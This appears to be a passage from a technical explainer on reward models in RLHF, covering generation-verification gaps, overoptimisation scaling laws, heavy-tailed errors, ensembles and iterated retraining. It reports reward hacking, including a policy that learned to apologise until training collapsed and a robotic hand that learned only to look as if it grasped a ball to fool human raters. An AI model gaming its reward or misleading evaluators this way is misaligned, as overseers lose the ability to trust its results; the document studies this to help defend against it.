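To see whether training finds such policies, they used Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt described a graph, and each pair of responses contained one correct cycle and one ordering of the vertices that was not a cycle. They trained both kinds of reward model from Pythia 1B:

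| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The implicit model was at least as good a judge as the explicit one, although it couldn't generate a single correct cycle, even for the training graphs. The two kinds of model were also equally accurate on held-out RewardMATH problems, which supports the same conclusion because solving a mathematics problem is usually harder than checking a solution.

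These results are strong evidence against the claim that implicit models must learn to generate before they can rank well. They are less informative about how many comparisons each model needs, because accuracies this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Repeating the experiment with much smaller training sets would show whether the explicit model learns faster.

Hamiltonian cycles may also be an unusually easy case for an implicit model. Suppose the reference policy has one chance in a million of completing a correct cycle after a given first vertex. With the factor of 148, the policy has to make that vertex only about 0.015% more likely relative to a vertex with no correct completions. It can leave the early tokens almost unchanged and mainly adjust the last few, where the text so far already shows whether the route works. If a correct final token has a probability of 10%,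 the policy raises it to about 94%. So when correct responses are very rare, the Q-function is nearly flat until the end and need not be much harder to learn than the reward. Good summaries are far more common, and their quality depends on choices throughout the text.

### Where the explanations conflict

The two explanations disagree most clearly about why implicit reward models are worse at ranking responses in held-out comparisons. Swamy and colleagues say these models have to learn something as complicated as a generator. Razin and colleagues say the models rely on particular tokens, and that the difficulty of generation doesn't matter.

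The two explanations also give different predictions for very short responses. Swamy and colleagues predict no gap for one-token responses, because the reward and the policy are then equally complicated. Razin and colleagues prove that there is a gap in that case if the test tokens did not appear in training. The small gain on two-word summaries seems to favour Swamy and colleagues, but they measured only the quality of the policies, not how well explicit and implicit reward models rank summaries made of words absent from the training comparisons.

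The ROUGE-L result fits both explanations. ROUGE-L labels depend on exact words, so a model that relies on particular tokens should be at less of a disadvantage when predicting them than when judging meaning.

Both explanations could be right about the quality of the final policy. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help reinforcement learning produce better policies than DPO, even if it doesn't explain the difference in ranking. They suggest reliance on tokens as another possible cause.

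The two accounts can share a mechanism. The theorem about simple rewards allows any subset of rewards, including those that are linear in the network's hidden states. Online training would then choose among policies that are optimal for rewards based largely on meaning, as Swamy and colleagues describe. But the restriction would come from the form of the reward model, and it could help even on tasks where writing a good response is no harder than recognising one.

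Swamy and colleagues predict that online training will have a larger advantage in tasks that need longer planning, such as extended conversations and work by AI agents. But if reliance on tokens is the main cause of the advantage, the gap wouldn't necessarily be wider in these tasks, and offline training might close much of it by using data with more varied wording.

### An experiment to separate them

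A better test would change the difficulty of generation and the wording of the responses separately, while keeping their length and the source of the labels fixed. A graph-routing task would suit this. In the easy version, the prompt lists the edges of a correct cycle first and in order, so the policy can copy them. In the hard version, the prompt lists all the edges in random order. Checking a route takes the same steps in both versions.

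To vary the wording, each prompt could give every vertex two names, such as "7" and "seven". All the training responses would use digits, and the test responses would use either digits or words. The graphs should be small enough for the starting model to find a few correct cycles, since online training can't reinforce routes that the policy never writes. The explanations predict an advantage for the explicit reward model in different places:

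| | Test responses use digits | Test responses use words |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle easy to find | Neither | Reliance on tokens |
| Cycle hard to find | Generation-verification gap | Both |

Researchers would train both kinds of reward model on training sets of several sizes and compare their rankings. They would then train policies with offline and online DPO for the same number of steps, using the explicit model to score some online runs and the implicit model to score others, and count the correct routes. Measuring rankings and policies in the same experiment would show whether a gap in ranking leads to a gap in policy performance.

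An easier test could use the Reddit comparisons. Researchers could paraphrase both summaries in each pair several times, keep the original label, and retrain the reward model and the offline policy on the enlarged dataset. They would need to check the paraphrases, because an inaccurate one could change which summary is better. If implicit models rely too much on particular tokens, the offline policy should improve more than the reward model, and the advantage of online training should shrink. If the main obstacle is instead that policies are harder to learn than rewards, most of the advantage should remain.

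## What happens when the learned peak is wrong

Online training benefits from an unseen reward peak only if the responses there are about as good as the reward model predicts. In the four-response example, pursuing a false peak halved the mean true reward. False peaks are also easier to encounter than true ones, because an overrated response can get a given score with lower true quality.

### Why search favours overrated responses

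Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed around zero with standard deviations $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_e$. A response with learned reward $\hat r$ then has an average true reward of

$$\hat r\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

With $\sigma_r=1$ and $\sigma_e=0.5$, 80% of a high score is real. With $\sigma_e=2$, only 20% is.

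The reward model's errors tend to be larger on responses unlike the preference data, where the comparisons constrain it less. Suppose half the candidate responses are familiar, with $\sigma_e=0.5$, and half are unfamiliar, with $\sigma_e=2$, while true quality has the same distribution in both halves. If we keep only candidates that score above 3, about 9% of the unfamiliar ones pass but only 0.4% of the familiar ones. Among the candidates we keep, unfamiliar responses outnumber familiar ones by about 25 to 1, although their average true quality is 0.8, compared with 2.7 for the familiar ones.

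So far, searching harder has brought disappointing gains but done no harm. The true reward starts to fall if unfamiliar responses are also worse on average than the reward model predicts. If they are worse by 1, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 increases the selected responses' mean learned reward from 2.2 to 4.0 but lowers their mean true reward from 0.14 to −0.08. When the learned reward keeps rising after the true reward has begun to fall, this is called *overoptimisation*.

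Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model chose the best of $N$ answers, and a much larger "gold" reward model judged the choice:

| N | Chosen answer | Learned reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
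| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer with ten samples, but a larger search replaced it with a wrong one, a tornado. Results for single questions are erratic, as the later rows show, and the decline is clear only in averages over many questions.

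Reinforcement learning can exploit a reward model's error more systematically, because it makes the overrated kind of response more common. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy learned to apologise and kept doing so until training collapsed.

### Measuring overoptimisation

Human labels are too expensive for measuring this decline in detail, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. This gold model labelled pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold reward.

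The gold reward first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average reward to zero. The curves fit two formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients that differ between the two methods, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much true reward the policy gains at first, and $\beta$ measures how quickly errors in the reward model reduce that gain.

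Setting the derivatives to zero gives the turning points. For best-of-N the derivative is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the true reward peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, where it equals $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$. For reinforcement learning it is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the true reward equals $\beta d$. Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients without listing the values, so the ones below are only illustrative:

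| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | 0.8 and 0.16 | 0.6 and 0.2 |
| d at the turning point | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the turning point | 6.25 | 55 |
| True reward at the turning point | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 25 | 403 |

Best-of-N has a KL divergence of $\log N-(N-1)/N$, so its turning point in this case is at about 1,400 samples. The best of 25 would give 84% of the largest possible gain. Online training can therefore succeed despite overoptimisation, as long as it stops early enough.

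Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported and probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence for the same gain.

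Larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly depended on the reward model's size, so a small fall in $\beta$ greatly increases the KL divergence at which the true reward peaks. In the illustrative case, cutting $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 almost doubles it, from 55 to 106. A larger policy made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold reward.

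These experiments measure disagreement between two reward models. The models may share errors that people would notice, so the exact coefficients may not carry over to human preferences.

### How far a given number of comparisons can take a policy

More comparisons should let a policy move further before the true reward falls, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how much further. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of all responses relevant. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

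$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ term reproduces the early square-root growth that Gao and colleagues observed. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, further movement can't raise the limit. More data raises it very slowly. With $p=1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 3,000 to 300,000 raises the data-limited maximum by only 24%.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached far better ($R^2=0.992$) than $M$ did (0.571). A plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when noise had flipped a third of the labels. The evidence is therefore stronger for slow growth than for the square root.

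The theory assumes that rewards are independent, so comparisons provide no information about a response that appears in none of them. This rules out a reward peak outside the data. But every test prompt in the experiments was new, so all the measured gains came from reward models that did extrapolate. The formula describes how quickly gains grow with data, and it can't show that extrapolation is useless.

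### Offline training also overoptimises

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model to score unfamiliar text. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. They tried seven strengths of the KL penalty for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

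As the penalty weakened and the policies moved further from the reference policy, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing, even though they had not yet trained on any pair twice. The smallest model overoptimised almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant to overoptimisation, with little or no decline at 6.9 billion parameters.

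The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fit about as well as the formula. The fit therefore doesn't show that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the same freedom outside the data that Xu and colleagues describe. To illustrate this, they trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two paths through a tree. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths outside that pair.

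Length accounts for part of the decline on summaries. The implicit rewards of smaller models followed summary length more closely, as if the models had learned that longer is better. But correcting for length during training did not remove the rise and fall.

An online policy can overoptimise by finding responses that the reward model overrates, and an offline policy can overoptimise without ever sampling such responses. This experiment has no online runs, so it can't show which kind of training leads to more overoptimisation. In Tang and colleagues' comparison, online policies usually did better than offline ones at equal KL divergence.

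### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it can be far too small if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for *heavy-tailed* learned rewards. A reward is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-at}$ for every positive $a$.

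As an example, suppose the reference policy's learned reward exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. A new policy raises that probability to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the reference policy:

| t | Reference probability of exceeding t | New probability | Gain in mean learned reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | one in a billion | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | one in $10^{18}$ | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

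The gain stays the same while the KL divergence approaches zero. In the second row, the policy matches the reference policy 99.999% of the time, so its average true reward hardly changes unless true rewards are also extreme. With a light tail such as $e^{-t}$, the same construction gains about 10 but requires a KL divergence of about 10, however large $t$ is.

Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed learned reward with a finite mean, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high mean learned reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. They call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. But they don't show that training would find such a policy. PPO could reinforce a one-in-a-billion response only after sampling it or finding intermediate responses that lead towards it. Bounding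 the learned reward rules out the problem, though it can introduce errors if the true reward is sometimes extreme.

The reward models tested looked light-tailed. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 samples from Llama 2 7B chat were roughly normal. A search for adversarial text found a response that scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33. A policy that produced this response 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the mean reward by only 0.026. These results are reassuring about ordinary reward models of that time, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible text, and later reward models could behave differently.

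Light-tailed errors alone do not guarantee that optimizing the learned reward improves the true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no maximum, then weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward grow without limit. This conflicts with the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in practice depend on response quality. In one of their examples, true rewards are normally distributed, and the reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly but makes large, unbiased errors on those in the middle. Selecting strongly for the learned reward then yields almost only middling responses whose errors happened to raise their scores.

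### Penalties, ensembles and cautious scores

The simplest response is a stronger KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO and found that, at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, a stronger penalty raised the learned reward but not the gold reward, so it worked like stopping early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. Stopping at the right point avoids the decline, but developers can't find that point from the learned reward alone, because it keeps rising afterward.

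To try to identify doubtful scores, developers train an ensemble of reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, then compare their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) considers three ways to combine the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average.

Suppose three of five reward models give response D a score of 5, and the other two assume the trend levels off and give it 3. Taking the average gives 4.2, so the policy still learns to favor D because of the three models' overestimate. Taking the lowest score gives 3, which removes D's advantage over C. Subtracting the variance, 0.96, from the average gives 3.24. If all five models extrapolate in a straight line and give D a 5, none of these three methods helps.

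Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles generalised better than single reward models, especially when their members were pretrained separately, not just fine-tuned separately. Some exploitation remained because every member made similar errors.

Ensembles take a lot of compute because each member has to score every sample. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore aims to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other compute-saving methods from earlier work, including putting several output layers on one shared network and averaging the parameters of several reward models.

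Like χPO, the cautious versions of these methods hold the policy back even when the peak is real. Disagreement between reward models shows that the comparisons don't determine D's value, but it doesn't show what that value is.

### Accuracy among the highest-scoring responses

Where a reward model makes its errors can matter more than how many it makes. The optimal policy depends on the exponential of the learned reward, so errors at high rewards affect the policy much more. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) develops this argument and concludes that overoptimisation comes mainly from inaccuracy among high-scoring responses.

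Suppose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the reference policy, and the KL penalty has β = 0.1. One reward model reverses the order of the worst 30% of responses, and another reverses the best 30%:

| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Mean true reward of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct throughout | 100% | 0.90 |
| Worst 30% reversed | 91% | 0.90 |
| Best 30% reversed | 91% | 0.78 |

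The two faulty models are equally accurate on random pairs, but only one does noticeable damage. Held-out accuracy, the usual measure of how well a reward model generalises, therefore doesn't show which one is harmful.

Accuracy is also a poor predictor of training speed. Razin and colleagues showed this in their experiments on reward variance, and they prove that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, the more accurate reward model can raise the true reward much more slowly. In one case, a perfectly accurate model raises it more slowly than a model that ranks every pair wrongly except those comparing one particular good response with a worse one.

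*Chasing the Tail* proposes scoring responses with a rubric of written criteria. A language model compares two responses, identifies what distinguishes them and adds that to the rubric. Comparing excellent responses this way could make the reward more accurate where it matters most. But the distinctions come from the language model's judgement, so the method may bring in that model's errors as well as its knowledge.

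### New labels on the policy's own samples

Penalties, ensembles and cautious scores all use only the original comparisons, so by the data-processing inequality they can't add information missing from those comparisons either. Pretraining may make one value for D more plausible than another, but only someone who judges D can supply new evidence about it.

A few comparisons may be enough to tell whether D is better than C. If D is worth 5, it beats C in 88% of comparisons, and if it is worth 0, it wins only 5%. In either case, the majority verdict of five comparisons would be right more than 98% of the time. The starting policy produces D once in a hundred samples, so labellers would rarely see it. After training towards the learned peak at β = 0.5, the policy produces D 69% of the time, so labellers judging its samples would see D often.

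Reusing old labels improves a reward model much less than collecting new ones. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on 2,000 comparisons and measured a held-out loss of 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes over the same comparisons gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 distinct comparisons gave 0.655.

They also used their formula to predict the benefit of repeated retraining. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is

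$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

With the illustrative coefficients and $d=7.4$, four rounds would raise the true reward from 1.5 to 3.5. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes the available improvement stays the same from round to round.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated retraining in a simulation. In each of four rounds, the current policy, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, wrote new pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model and ran PPO. Most results cover eight random seeds.

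In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept a positive gold reward at that distance. Pooling all the comparisons worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 also prevented the collapse. That version had no more comparisons than the first round, so the source of the samples must have mattered as well as their number.

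Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from the supervised model each round was the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, the policy's average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, because a policy that had already overoptimised was hard to correct. Averaging the scores of reward models from successive rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one. With a larger reward model of 160 million parameters, both averaging the scores and taking the lowest performed nearly as well as pooling the data.

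The gold model in this simulation is consistent and, by definition, correct. Human labellers are inconsistent and can be wrong, and new labels can't correct an error that the labellers share. Gao and colleagues recall an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human judgements, learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. People watching the same view would have kept rewarding this behaviour, however many labels they gave.
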